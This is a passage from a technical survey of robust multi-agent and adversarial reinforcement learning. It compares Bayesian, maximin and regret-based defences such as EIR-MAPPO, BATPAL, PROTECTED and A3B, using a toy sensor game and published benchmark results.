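If attackers always strike at once, q′ is 0 and the agent can safely follow. If they always wait, q′ is still 0.5 and the agent should take the detour. The agent does not know which kind of attacker it might face, but the policy above guarantees 13 against either.

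Longer games make trusting first more attractive. Suppose the agent follows reports until one is false, then takes the detour in every later round. Each honest round earns it 4 more than a detour would, so the most damaging attacker lies in the first round, leaving the agent 6 worse off than a detour would. Over n rounds, this policy guarantees more than n detours if q is below 2n/(2n + 3). That limit is 0.4 for one round, about 0.57 for two and 0.87 for ten.

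### Choosing before or after the evidence

Game theorists distinguish choices by what the player knows when making them. In Brown University's *Bayesian Games*, a player choosing ex ante knows nobody's type, a player at the interim stage knows its own, and a player choosing ex post knows everyone's. In the sensor game, an attacker knows that it is present. The agent has only one type, so it learns nothing new at the interim stage and has to learn from play whether an attacker is present. Work on robust reinforcement learning uses "ex interim" more broadly, to mean choosing each action according to the agent's belief given its history so far.

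A player often ends up with the same policy whether it chooses before or after learning its type. *Analyzing Bayesian Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines a player's ex ante expected utility as the average of its interim expected utilities, weighted by the probability of each of its types. A plan that maximizes this average must also be best for every type with positive probability, because otherwise the player could raise the average by changing the plan only for a type where it wasn't best.

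The same argument applies to histories. An agent can choose a complete plan, such as "follow, then follow again or detour", before the first round. It loses something by choosing in advance only if the plan ignores the evidence. For example, an agent that had to make the same choice in both rounds could guarantee no more than 12.

### Teammates who may be compromised

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) applies this idea to teams. In a Byzantine failure, a team member may do anything, and the others do not know who has failed. The paper's model, the Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP, gives each teammate i a type θᵢ at the start of an episode, 0 for cooperative and 1 for adversarial. If θᵢ is 1, an adversary chooses that teammate's actions until the episode ends. The paper concentrates on cases with at most one adversary.

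In an ex interim equilibrium, the team's policy achieves

max over π of Σ p(θ | H) × min over π̂ of V_θ(s), summed over the types θ,

where H is the history, π̂ is the adversary's policy and V_θ(s) is the team's expected future reward from state s if the types are θ. The ex ante version uses the prior p(θ) in place of p(θ | H) and never updates it. Li and colleagues place earlier robust methods for teams in this category. They prove that both equilibria exist, if the policies may randomise, when everything except the set of types is finite, that set is compact and the policies are stationary.

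They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante one, meaning that it earns at least as much against the worst adversary, whatever the true type. They assume finitely many types, each with a positive prior probability, and beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. The team's belief then converges to the true type, and a policy that is optimal for that type cannot do worse than any other.

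The convergence step requires evidence that distinguishes the types. While a compromised teammate behaves exactly like an ally, the team's belief does not change. The result also does not account for the reward lost before the belief converges. In the two-round sensor game, an attacker who strikes in the first round limits the adaptive policy to a reward of 6, half of what two detours earn, and the game ends before the policy can recover the loss. The theorem's ex ante policy never updates its prior, so the comparison does not cover a plan made in advance that responds to evidence.

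### Learning to recognise an adversary

A deployed agent cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly, because it does not know its teammates' policies. Li and colleagues therefore train a recurrent network to estimate the types from an agent's history, and the agent's policy takes this estimate as an input. The true types are available during training, so the network can learn from its errors.

The EIR-MAPPO algorithm builds on MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. It trains the adversary on more experience than the agents, so that the adversary stays close to a best response while the agents change slowly. The convergence proof assumes, among other things, that a globally stable equilibrium exists. Half of the training episodes have no adversary, and in the other half each of the N teammates is equally likely to be the adversary.

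One test is a two-player game that lasts 100 steps. The players need to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. An agent should be predictable if its partner is reliable, but choose at random if its partner is an adversary, because random choices succeed half the time whatever the adversary does. No single way of playing suits both partners, so the agent has to work out which one it has.

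The other tests are Level-Based Foraging, in which four agents gather food together, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three, in which one of the four may be an adversary. In all three tasks, EIR-MAPPO scored close to the highest reward available under attack and about as well as agents that knew the true types. Without an attack, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Averaged over a wider range of disturbances, including random teammates and false observations, it beat the alternatives by about 6% in the first two tasks and 25% in StarCraft.

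Li and colleagues also tested their method without the belief network. In StarCraft, agents without the network sometimes mistook an advancing adversary for an ally coming to help. Two of them retreated, which left a weak teammate exposed to enemy fire. Agents with the network moved damaged units behind healthy ones and concentrated their fire.

Two details make the results less conclusive. During training, the researchers saved versions of the agents that had become more robust without losing cooperative reward, which favoured agents with little conservatism. They also trained the test adversaries only with PPO, and Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments showed that testing against PPO attackers can badly overstate robustness.

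### Several types of adversary

With only two types per teammate, an agent still prepares for the worst attacker whenever it suspects one. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Unknown Adversaries*, object that a real adversary may have a goal other than causing the most damage, or may be a faulty machine. Training can also settle on a poor local solution or overfit to one style of attack. Their method, BATPAL, divides adversaries into types by how much damage they do.

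The researchers first train an ordinary team, π₀, without an adversary. The severity of an adversary policy ρ is then

(V_max − V(π₀, ρ)) / (V_max − V_min),

where V(π₀, ρ) is the ordinary team's expected return against ρ, V_max is its return without an attack, and V_min is its return against the worst attack on the same teammate. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and BATPAL divides that range into K equal levels. In a StarCraft battle called 2s3z, V_max is 15.3 and V_min is 4. With K = 4, the mildest attackers leave the ordinary team with at least 12.5, and the most severe leave it with less than 6.8. The battle has five agents, so there are 20 adversarial types, one for each combination of victim and level.

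For each type, BATPAL trains an adversary that does as much damage as it can to the current robust team while its severity against π₀ stays within the level. If l and h are the lowest and highest returns that the level allows, the adversary minimises

V(π, ρ) − λ log(V(π₀, ρ) − l) − λ log(h − V(π₀, ρ)),

where λ is a small positive weight. The logarithms impose a steep penalty as the adversary approaches either limit, which keeps the types distinct. The robust team trains against all of them, with a belief network that estimates both the victim and the severity.

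Kazari and Dán prove, for fully visible states, that a policy designed for level k loses at most k/K of V_max − V_min compared with the best policy for the attacker it meets. In 2s3z, the bound is about 2.8 for the mildest level and 11.3 for the most severe, and the latter is no better than the bound with a single type. The bound applies to a policy that prepares for the correct level, but the deployed team has to infer the level.

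They compared BATPAL with MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO and RAP, an earlier method that trains against a population of worst-case adversaries. The "known type" team trained against the specific attacker it then faced. Each entry gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score over ten attacks. The StarCraft scores are win rates. The others are rewards on a scale from 0, the lowest reward in the comparison, to about 1.

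| Task | MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | RAP | BATPAL | Known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.97; 0.00 | 0.59; 0.00 | 0.71; 0.15 | 1.00; 0.26 | 1.00; 0.35 |
| Spread | 0.99; 0.53 | 0.97; 0.47 | 0.57; 0.00 | 1.00; 0.61 | 1.00; 0.66 |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 0.96; 0.00 | 0.96; 0.07 | 0.94; 0.08 | 0.98; 0.38 | 1.00; 0.64 |
| StarCraft MMM | 1.00; 0.37 | 0.98; 0.61 | 1.00; 0.74 | 1.00; 0.78 | 1.00; 0.84 |

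BATPAL lost no measurable reward when nobody attacked. EIR-MAPPO did lose reward in Level-Based Foraging, where its actual reward was about 0.60, compared with 0.73 for MAPPO, so having a belief about the adversary does not by itself keep a policy from being too cautious.

The lowest scores favour BATPAL somewhat, because four of the ten attacks came from its own training. On the three attacks that no method had trained against, BATPAL still had the best score of the four trained methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. It was less dominant in another StarCraft battle, 11m, where it won only 29% of games against the attacker trained to beat EIR-MAPPO, while EIR-MAPPO won 51%.

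The belief network accounts for much of the protection. Without it, BATPAL's win rate in 2s3z against an unfamiliar attacker that minimised the team's reward fell from 72% to 33%. Telling the team the true type during training was almost as bad, at 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the type label shows how severe an attack is but not what the attacker does, so it can mislead a team that meets a new attack.

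The number of levels can matter as much. Against the same attacker, the team won 16% of games with three levels, 72% with four and 79% with five. In MMM, the results hardly changed.

BATPAL took 10% to 19% longer to train than EIR-MAPPO for the same number of simulator steps. Allowing for several compromised teammates is harder because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. In MMM, a team trained for three compromised members won no games when an attacker controlled three of them and minimised the reward.

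### Where the prior comes from

Neither method estimates its prior from real attacks. EIR-MAPPO assumes that half of all episodes have an adversary. BATPAL uses a uniform prior over its types, so episodes without an adversary are a minority in training. BATPAL still performed well without an attack, which suggests that the prior matters less when the agent can soon recognise the type.

Maintenance records may give a reasonable prior for hardware faults. Attacks are harder to count because the records omit those nobody noticed. The attack rate may also depend on the defence. Suppose attackers are present in 10% of runs of the single-round sensor game (q = 0.1), and the agent follows every report. If this policy attracts more attackers and q rises to 0.5, the guarantee falls from 9 to 5, which is less than the detour earns. The maximin guarantee does not depend on how often attackers appear.

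The probabilities an agent starts with, its prior, can have lasting effects, even though a few observations can change a belief quickly. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that this quick change makes it tempting to start with equal probabilities. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested ten ways of setting the prior in 78 small repeated games. The agent had ten candidate types for its opponent, always including the correct one. It usually identified the correct type within 20 rounds, yet the prior significantly affected its average payoff in matches of 100 to 10,000 rounds.

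Their explanation is that different priors lead to different opening moves, and an opponent that adapts to those moves plays differently from then on. An agent that plans far enough ahead can recover from a poor start, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of moves it considers. Planning only slightly further ahead sometimes made the prior matter more.

Albrecht and colleagues suggest computing the prior automatically. One of their methods chooses the probabilities that minimise the expected loss from planning for the wrong type. Such a prior can produce a good policy, but it does not estimate how often attackers appear.

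### What a wrong prior costs

In a single round of the sensor game, a wrong prior does not lower the guarantee if it falls on the same side of 0.4 as the true probability q. Otherwise it lowers the guarantee by |10(1 − q) − 6|.

| Assumed q | True q | Policy chosen | Guarantee | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Follow | 7 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Follow | 4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Follow | 0 | 6 |
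| 0.5 | 0.05 | Detour | 6 | 9.5 |

Over many rounds, learning limits the loss from trusting too much. An agent that stops following reports after the first false one loses at most 6 compared with always taking the detour, even if an attacker is present in every round.

Too much caution can be harder to correct. If the agent learns about a report only by acting on it, an agent that always takes the detour gets no evidence that its prior is wrong, so it keeps losing 4 in every round without an attacker. An agent that plans over many rounds can avoid this by trusting an early report as a test. A prior of exactly 0 or 1 is worse, because no evidence can change it under Bayes' rule.

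### Attackers who are hard to detect

The agent can learn whether an attacker is present only if an attacker would behave differently from a harmless environment. Each true report multiplies the odds that an attacker is present by 1 − f, where f is the probability that an attacker would falsify a report. If the agent's initial belief that an attacker is present is q = 0.5, ten true reports lower it to about 0.001 when f = 0.5, but only to about 0.26 when f = 0.1.

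The second attacker is harder to detect but does less harm, since following its reports earns 9 on average. Kazari and Dán describe a similar trade-off in teams, where more damaging attacks generally make the victim's behaviour look more abnormal. They tested two attackers that balanced damage against the risk of detection. Against one of them, BATPAL fell further short of the known-type team in all four tasks than it did against the attacker that only minimised reward. In 2s3z the shortfall was 31 percentage points instead of 3. Against the other, which put more weight on looking normal, the shortfall grew in both StarCraft battles but shrank in the remaining two tasks.

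An attacker gives up less by staying hidden when some rounds matter more than others. Suppose the second round of the two-round sensor game is worth five times as much as the first. The attacker then gives up little by reporting honestly in the first round, so the policy that trusts a second report after a true first one guarantees only ½ × 60 + ½ × 10 = 35. Taking the detour in both rounds earns 36. The agent can do better by following the first report and then, if it was true, following the second with probability one-third. This guarantees about 38.3, whether the attacker lies in the first round or waits until the second.

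## Regret and adaptation during deployment

Regret gives designers a way to compare policies without estimating how often attackers appear. As before, the regret of a policy π against an adversary ν is

regret(π, ν) = max over π′ of J(π′, ν) − J(π, ν).

A minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret over all ν in N. Like a maximin policy, it needs a threat model, but it doesn't need probabilities.

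### Minimax regret in the sensor game

Suppose the adversary can falsify at most 60% of reports. That is above the threshold of 0.4, so the maximin policy still always takes the detour. Going against the report never earns more than 6 within this limit, so the agent only has to choose between following the report and taking the detour.

If the agent follows with probability x, it earns 6 + x(4 − 10f). When nobody attacks (f = 0), following would have earned 10, so its regret is 4(1 − x). At f = 0.6, the detour would have earned 6, so its regret is 2x. For f between 0 and 0.6, its regret never exceeds the larger of these two values. The two regrets are equal at x = 2/3.

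| The agent's policy | Return at f = 0 | Return at f = 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Follow with probability 2/3, otherwise detour | 8.67 | 4.67 | 1.33 |
| Always detour | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The minimax-regret policy earns 2.67 more than the detour when nobody attacks, but its worst-case return is 1.33 lower. A unit of reward lost to caution adds as much regret as a unit lost to an attack. If a crash is much worse than a slow journey, the designer has to put that difference into the rewards.

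The next table shows how the policy changes with the largest share of reports that the adversary can falsify.

| Largest f | Probability of following | Natural return | Worst-case return | Maximin guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.41 | 0.98 | 9.90 | 5.90 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 8.67 | 4.67 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Unlike the maximin policy, which switches to the detour at a limit of 0.4, the minimax-regret policy changes gradually. At a limit of 0.41, its guaranteed return is 0.10 lower than the detour's, but it earns 3.90 more when nobody attacks. If the adversary can falsify everything, both policies always take the detour, so minimizing regret makes the agent less cautious here only because the threat model limits the adversary.

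### Regret over many episodes

A fixed policy has to compromise between the attackers it might meet. An agent that plays many episodes can instead learn from its results. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a method of this kind called PROTECTED, for attackers who falsify observations. At the start of episode t, the agent chooses a policy πᵗ based on its earlier rewards, and the attacker chooses any νᵗ that the threat model allows. After T episodes, the agent's regret is

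Regret(T) = max over π of Σₜ [J(π, νᵗ) − J(πᵗ, νᵗ)].

The aim is sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Regret is measured against the best single policy for all T episodes, not against the best response in each one. If an attacker in the original sensor game alternates between falsifying every report and falsifying none, the best single policy is the detour. An agent that averages 6 then has no regret, although an agent that knew which kind of episode was coming would average 10.

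Low regret also preserves the maximin guarantee in the long run. The best single policy earns at least as much as the maximin policy, which averages at least v per episode, so an agent with average regret r averages at least v − r. As r approaches zero, the agent's average return in the sensor game would approach 6 or more against any attacker and 10 if nobody attacked, a combination that no fixed policy can achieve.

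### Why sublinear regret is not always possible

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee expected regret below p · T^α against every sequence of attackers, where p is a polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps, and α is less than 1.

The example has a good state, a bad state and a dummy state. The agent starts in the good state. At each step, one of two actions keeps it there and the other sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 for being in the good state at the last step. The attacker always shows the agent the dummy state, so the agent cannot tell when it has made a mistake and learns only whether the whole sequence of actions worked.

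With H steps, the agent has 2ᴴ action sequences to search, or about a million for H = 20. (The correct action must be able to vary between steps; otherwise, the agent could succeed by repeating one action.) If the agent could see the true state, it could find the correct action for each step separately.

The attacker in this example never changes its behaviour, so the difficulty comes entirely from the hidden state. The result holds even if the attacker can choose only between the true observation and one false one in each state, though the false one has to hide a large difference in rewards and transitions. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the result still holds when false readings must be close to the true ones and nearby states behave similarly, as they often do in robot control.

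### Choosing among a few prepared policies

PROTECTED avoids this search by having the agent choose from a small set of K policies prepared in advance. The agent treats each policy as one arm of a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The agent uses a standard algorithm called EXP3:

1. Start with the same probability for every policy.
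2. Draw a policy from the current probabilities, use it for a whole episode and record the total reward.
3. Divide that reward by the probability of having drawn the policy. Count 0 for the others.
4. Add up each policy's scores so far, and set its new probability proportional to exp(η × total score), where η is a learning rate.

The division in step 3 makes up for the episodes in which the agent used other policies. If a policy earns 0.6 each time and the agent uses it one time in five, its score is 3 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.6.

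If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, the average regret relative to the best policy in the set is at most

2H × √(K log K / T).

With five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 0.2H, or a fifth of the largest possible total reward. Reducing it to 0.01H would take about 320,000 episodes. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The set may also lack a good policy against some attacker. Liu and colleagues define the set's gap as the most that its best policy falls short of the best possible policy against any one attacker. The full average regret is at most the regret within the set plus this gap.

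### Finding the set

A policy is dominated if some mixture of the policies already in the set does at least as well against every attacker. Adding a dominated policy to the set brings no benefit. In the sensor game with f at most 0.6, taking the detour dominates going against the report, and a set containing only following the report and taking the detour has a gap of 0.

In training, PROTECTED starts with one policy and repeatedly adds the policy that solves

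max over π of min over mixtures ω of max over ν of [J(π, ν) − J(ω, ν)],

where ω ranges over mixtures of the policies in the set. The solution is the policy with the largest advantage that no mixture can remove. In the original sensor game, suppose the first policy is to follow. The method then adds going against the report, which earns 10 more when every report is false. Next it adds the detour, which earns 6 when an equal mixture of the first two earns 5. No further policy has an advantage, so the method stops.

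The double oracle algorithm also builds a population of policies, but it searches for the best mixture against a hostile opponent. PROTECTED needs a good reply to every attacker, including weak ones, so it trains its attacker to expose a difference between the new policy and the old ones instead of minimising the agent's reward.

Liu and colleagues prove that an exact version of the method reaches any chosen gap δ > 0 after adding finitely many policies. If each step has a unique solution, this version needs at most one more policy than the smallest set with no gap. Their implementation trains neural networks on a lower bound for the objective, so these guarantees do not directly apply to it.

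Even the smallest adequate set of policies can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. Liu and colleagues prove this with a problem that has two states and two actions. At each step, the two states are equally likely, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the true state. The attacker shows the agent either the true state or the other one. Over H steps, the attacker can choose among 2ᴴ sequences of swaps, and each has its own perfect reply. Any set with fewer than 2ᴴ policies has a gap of at least 1/4.

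For ten steps, that means 1,024 policies. However, the loss in the theorem is only a quarter of the reward for one step, while the best reply earns 10 over the episode. The example therefore does not rule out a much smaller set that is nearly good enough.

### How PROTECTED performed

Liu and colleagues tested five-policy sets on the four simulated bodies used in the ATLA experiments and compared PROTECTED with ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR. The table gives the best score of those three methods, followed by PROTECTED's score. SA-RL is the learned attack from the ATLA work, and PA-AD is a later version that finds strong attacks more efficiently.

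| Simulated body | No attack | SA-RL attack | PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3616; 3652 | 2390; 2526 | 2579; 2896 |
| Walker2d | 4178; 6319 | 3770; 6085 | 2722; 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6289; 7095 | 5365; 5089 | 4269; 4411 |
| Ant | 5596; 5769 | 3822; 4524 | 3164; 4312 |

PROTECTED had the highest average score in 19 of 20 comparisons, which included random noise and an attack based on estimated values. The exception was the SA-RL attack on HalfCheetah, where WocaR scored 5365 and PROTECTED scored 5089. Several of PROTECTED's leads were small. For example, it led by 317 on Hopper under the PA-AD attack, but its standard deviation across episodes was 723.

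Each attacker accounted for the agent's adaptation by searching for a fixed attack that minimised the reward of the agent's best reply from the set. Liu and colleagues report results for the strongest of 108 trained attackers.

In another test, on Ant, an attacker started and stopped attacking at regular or random intervals. PROTECTED's probabilities of choosing each of its policies shifted after these changes, and its average reward stayed above that of the two fixed policies in the comparison.

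To find out how much of the improvement comes from learning during deployment, Liu and colleagues put the three older policies into a set and let EXP3 choose among them. Under PA-AD, this set scored 3158 on Walker2d and 3246 on Ant, still far below PROTECTED. The improvement therefore also comes from having better policies to choose from.

Training luck may explain part of this. The reported scores are medians over 21 trained agents, and the best WocaR agent beat the best PROTECTED agent on Hopper and HalfCheetah under PA-AD. Liu and colleagues suggest that older methods can find good policies but often settle on worse ones, and that searching for different policies makes training more reliable. The table that reports these best scores gives PROTECTED's median on Walker2d as 4239, but the main results give 5803. The lower figure and its standard deviation match those for WocaR's best score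 in the same table, so it may be a copying error.

The main results do not include an agent trained without robustness, so they cannot show how much natural return PROTECTED gives up. The ordinary PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 allow a rough comparison, though the two studies trained their agents separately. Without an attack, PROTECTED beats the PPO agents on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant and nearly equals them on HalfCheetah (7095 against 7117), so the comparison shows no clear loss from caution.

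The agent needed up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy for an unfamiliar attacker, and it may choose badly in many of those episodes. Training took about twice as long as for PA-ATLA or WocaR. But in these tasks, a set of only three policies was enough to beat the older methods under PA-AD.

### Regret as the damage done by an attack

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train a fixed policy that needs no adaptation period. They use "regret" for a different quantity:

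V^π(z) − V^{π,μ}(z),

where z is the observed state, the first term is the policy's value without an adversary, and the second is the same policy's value against the adversary μ. This measures how much damage the attack does. It does not compare the policy with a better one.

Minimising damage alone gives the agent no reason to collect reward, so a useless policy can score perfectly on this measure. In the sensor game, the largest damage is 10 for following the report and 0 for taking the detour. It is also 0 for always going against the report, because that policy earns nothing without an attack, and an attack can only increase its reward.

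Exact damage is also hard to minimise, since the designer would have to consider every possible adversary. Belaire and colleagues use an approximation called cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

δ(z) = R(z, π(z)) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, π(z)) + γ E[δ(z′)],

where N(z) contains the true states that the adversary could have disguised as z. At each step, CCER adds the largest drop in immediate reward that a disguise could cause. The best plan from the next step onwards is always part of the best plan from now, so standard learning algorithms can minimise it.

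The approximation misses some delayed harm because CCER predicts the next state as if the observation had been true. For example, a wrong action may earn the same immediate reward as the right one but lead into a trap. The approximation also gives little guidance when rewards are rare. Belaire and colleagues found this in the video game Pong, where one of their methods scored 14 under attack, while the older method WocaR scored about 19 or 20.

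They built three methods on CCER:

- RAD-DRN learns to choose the action with the lowest CCER. Belaire and colleagues note that this can be too conservative, so they add a final stage that weighs CCER against ordinary value.
- RAD-PPO uses CCER in place of reward in the PPO algorithm.
- RAD-CHT trains against a series of adversaries. The first acts at random, and each later one responds to a mixture of the earlier agents.

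In a highway-driving task, each finished agent faced a new attacker trained against it, which could falsify readings by about 20% more than the agents had been trained for. Under attack, an ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 22.8 to 13.6. The score for RADIAL, which trains agents to act consistently across similar observations, fell from 28.6 to 2.4, while RAD-PPO's fell only from 21.0 to 20.6. Without an attack, RAD-PPO scored 8% lower than ordinary PPO and 27% lower than RADIAL.

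The robot tests used simpler attacks that plan one step at a time. Against one of these attacks, RAD-PPO scored 2783 on Hopper, while WocaR scored 1510. A stronger, long-range attack later removed most of that advantage.

### Adversarial counterfactual error

That later comparison comes from Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*. They argue that a defence should estimate which true state lies behind a suspicious observation, instead of assuming the worst one. Their objective, the adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE), is

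V(s_o) − U(b),

where V(s_o) is the policy's value if the observed state s_o is true and nobody attacks, and U(b) is its value under attack when the agent's belief about the true state is b. As in the previous definition, both terms use the same policy, so this is again a measure of damage.

The version they minimise, C-ACoE, adds up differences in immediate reward:

δ(s_o, b) = R(s_o, π) − R(b, π) + γ E[δ(s_o′, b′)].

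Here R(b, π) is the average reward under the belief, whereas CCER uses the minimum reward. An unlikely but disastrous true state therefore has less influence on the policy than it does under CCER.

C-ACoE provably differs from ACoE by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the largest value of any state and Ξ limits how far the attack can change the probabilities of what comes next. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, K can be 100, which makes the bound 9,900Ξ. Since the values cannot exceed 100, the bound is informative only if Ξ is below about 0.01.

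An exact belief would require Bayes' rule and a model of the environment. Belaire and colleagues use two shortcuts based on the current observation:

- A2B gives a possible true state more weight if disguising it as s_o would change the agent's action probabilities more.
- A3B compares that change with the largest change the attacker could have caused from the same true state. If the attacker had a much better disguise available, the state gets less weight.

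Both shortcuts give the observed state the lowest weight, because showing the agent the true state has no effect. They therefore treat observations as suspect even if attacks are rare. The agent avoids excessive caution by also maximising ordinary reward, and a parameter λ sets the weight on C-ACoE. The designer still has to choose λ, as with the weight ω in OA-TD3.

The table gives natural returns, then returns under PA-AD. RAD is the earlier regret-based method, and "PROTECTED, fixed" is PROTECTED without learning during deployment.

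| Simulated body | PPO | WocaR | RAD | A3B | PROTECTED, fixed | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4128; 167 | 3136; 2387 | 3473; 2403 | 3766; 2580 | 3573; 2210 | 3652; 2896 |
| Walker2d | 5002; 427 | 4594; 3895 | 4743; 3864 | 5341; 4931 | 5019; 4480 | 6319; 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 5794; −388 | 5220; 4148 | 4426; 4233 | 5538; 4478 | 4777; 2331 | 7095; 4411 |
| Ant | 5620; −121 | 5421; 2779 | 4780; 2756 | 5580; 3205 | 4620; 3103 | 5769; 4312 |

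RAD and WocaR are almost equally robust here, but RAD's natural return is 5% to 24% lower than PPO's. A3B's natural return is at most 9% lower than PPO's, and on Walker2d it is higher. A3B is also more robust than RAD on all four bodies. This supports averaging over possible true states instead of preparing for the worst one.

The size of the loss depends heavily on which ordinary agent is the baseline. The PPO agent in the first of Belaire's two papers earned only 2741 on Hopper without an attack, compared with 4128 here. A3B's score of 3766 is 37% above 2741 but 9% below 4128.

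Without learning during deployment, PROTECTED's natural return on HalfCheetah falls by a third and its return under PA-AD falls by nearly half. With this learning, PROTECTED beats A3B under PA-AD on three of the four bodies. A3B, which needs no practice episodes, wins six of eight comparisons under two simpler attacks.

The PA-AD comparison may be uneven. PROTECTED's scores match those that Liu and colleagues published, including the standard deviations, so they were probably measured against different attackers from the ones Belaire and colleagues trained for 500 episodes each.

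One objection to PROTECTED is that an agent such as a car cannot wait 800 episodes to adapt, or adapt only after a catastrophe. The wait may be acceptable for software that handles thousands of low-stakes requests a day. Another objection is that PROTECTED changes its probabilities only between episodes, although useful evidence may arrive at every step.

### Attackers who react to the agent

PROTECTED minimises regret, which compares the agent's reward with what another policy would have earned against the same sequence of attackers ν¹, …, νᵀ. This comparison holds the attacks fixed, but an attacker who watches the agent and adjusts would have attacked another policy differently.

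Suppose an attacker in the sensor game learns how often the agent follows reports and falsifies the same share of them. An agent that follows with probability x then earns

10x(1 − x) + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 4x − 10x².

The best choice is x = 0.2, which earns 6.4. The attacker then falsifies 20% of reports. Following every report would have earned 8 against that attack, so ordinary regret is 1.6 per episode. But if the agent started following every report, all of them would be false and it would earn nothing.

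Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, uses a measure that accounts for this reaction. A partially observable Markov game is another name for a POSG. Policy regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy, assuming that the adversary had responded to that policy:

PR(T) = max over π of Σₜ [J(π, R(π)) − J(πᵗ, νᵗ)],

where R(π) is the attack the adversary settles on if the agent keeps using π. In the example, the agent with x = 0.2 has no policy regret.

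Arora proves that an agent can achieve sublinear policy regret under these main assumptions:

- **Limited memory.** The adversary follows one fixed rule that depends only on the agent's last m policies.
- **Smooth response.** A small change in the agent's expected actions, given what the adversary has seen, causes only a small change in the adversary's response.
- **Weakly revealing observations.** If two models of the environment differ in a way that matters, the difference shows up in the agent's next κ observations.

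There are also technical conditions. For example, the true model must be among those the agent considers, and every possible course of events must have a probability above some minimum.

The algorithm keeps all the models that fit the data reasonably well and selects the model and policy with the highest predicted return. It uses that policy for m − 1 episodes, so that the adversary can settle into its response, then starts collecting data. It keeps the policy for up to 2 episodes in the first round, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on, but stops early if the data contradict the chosen model. Arora shows that this test is necessary, because with a fixed schedule an optimistic mistake can last so long that policy regret grows in proportion to T.

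Ignoring logarithmic factors, policy regret over T episodes of H steps is at most about

H√(β d T) + mH,

where d measures how many different ways the model can be wrong, and β how closely a model must fit the data. For fixed β and d, average regret therefore halves when T quadruples. No algorithm can improve on the growth with √(dT), even if the agent sees the true state and the adversary never reacts. Arora also extends the result to adversaries whose memory fades gradually.

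Since β and d depend on the size of the game, the guarantee can still be very weak. For a game given as tables, d includes the factor |S|²|A₁||A₂||O₁|^κ|O₂|^κ. With ten states, and two actions and ten observations for each player, that factor is 40,000 if κ = 1 and 400 million if κ = 3. The result bounds only the number of episodes, and Arora gives no efficient way to find the optimistic policy. Finding it is at least as hard as planning in a POMDP.

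This result is consistent with the impossibility proof of Liu and colleagues. In their example, the attacker shows the same dummy state at every step, so no short run of observations reveals whether the agent has gone wrong. Arora's third assumption excludes such cases, unless κ is so large that the bound becomes exponential. Liu and colleagues also allow the attacker to change its policy arbitrarily between episodes, while Arora's adversary must follow a fixed rule.

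The other assumptions matter too. Arora cites proofs that sublinear policy regret is impossible against an adversary with unlimited memory and can be impossible if the adversary's response is not smooth.

A perfectly hostile attacker usually fails the smoothness condition. In the sensor game, such an attacker switches from falsifying no reports to falsifying all of them as soon as the agent is more likely to follow a report than to go against it. The condition also compares the agent's and adversary's actions at the same step. In the two-stage sensor game, the agent only waits while the adversary chooses, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who reacts to how the agent will later use the report.

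When the attacker is perfectly hostile, R(π) is the most damaging attack on π, so Arora's measure uses the maximin policy for comparison.
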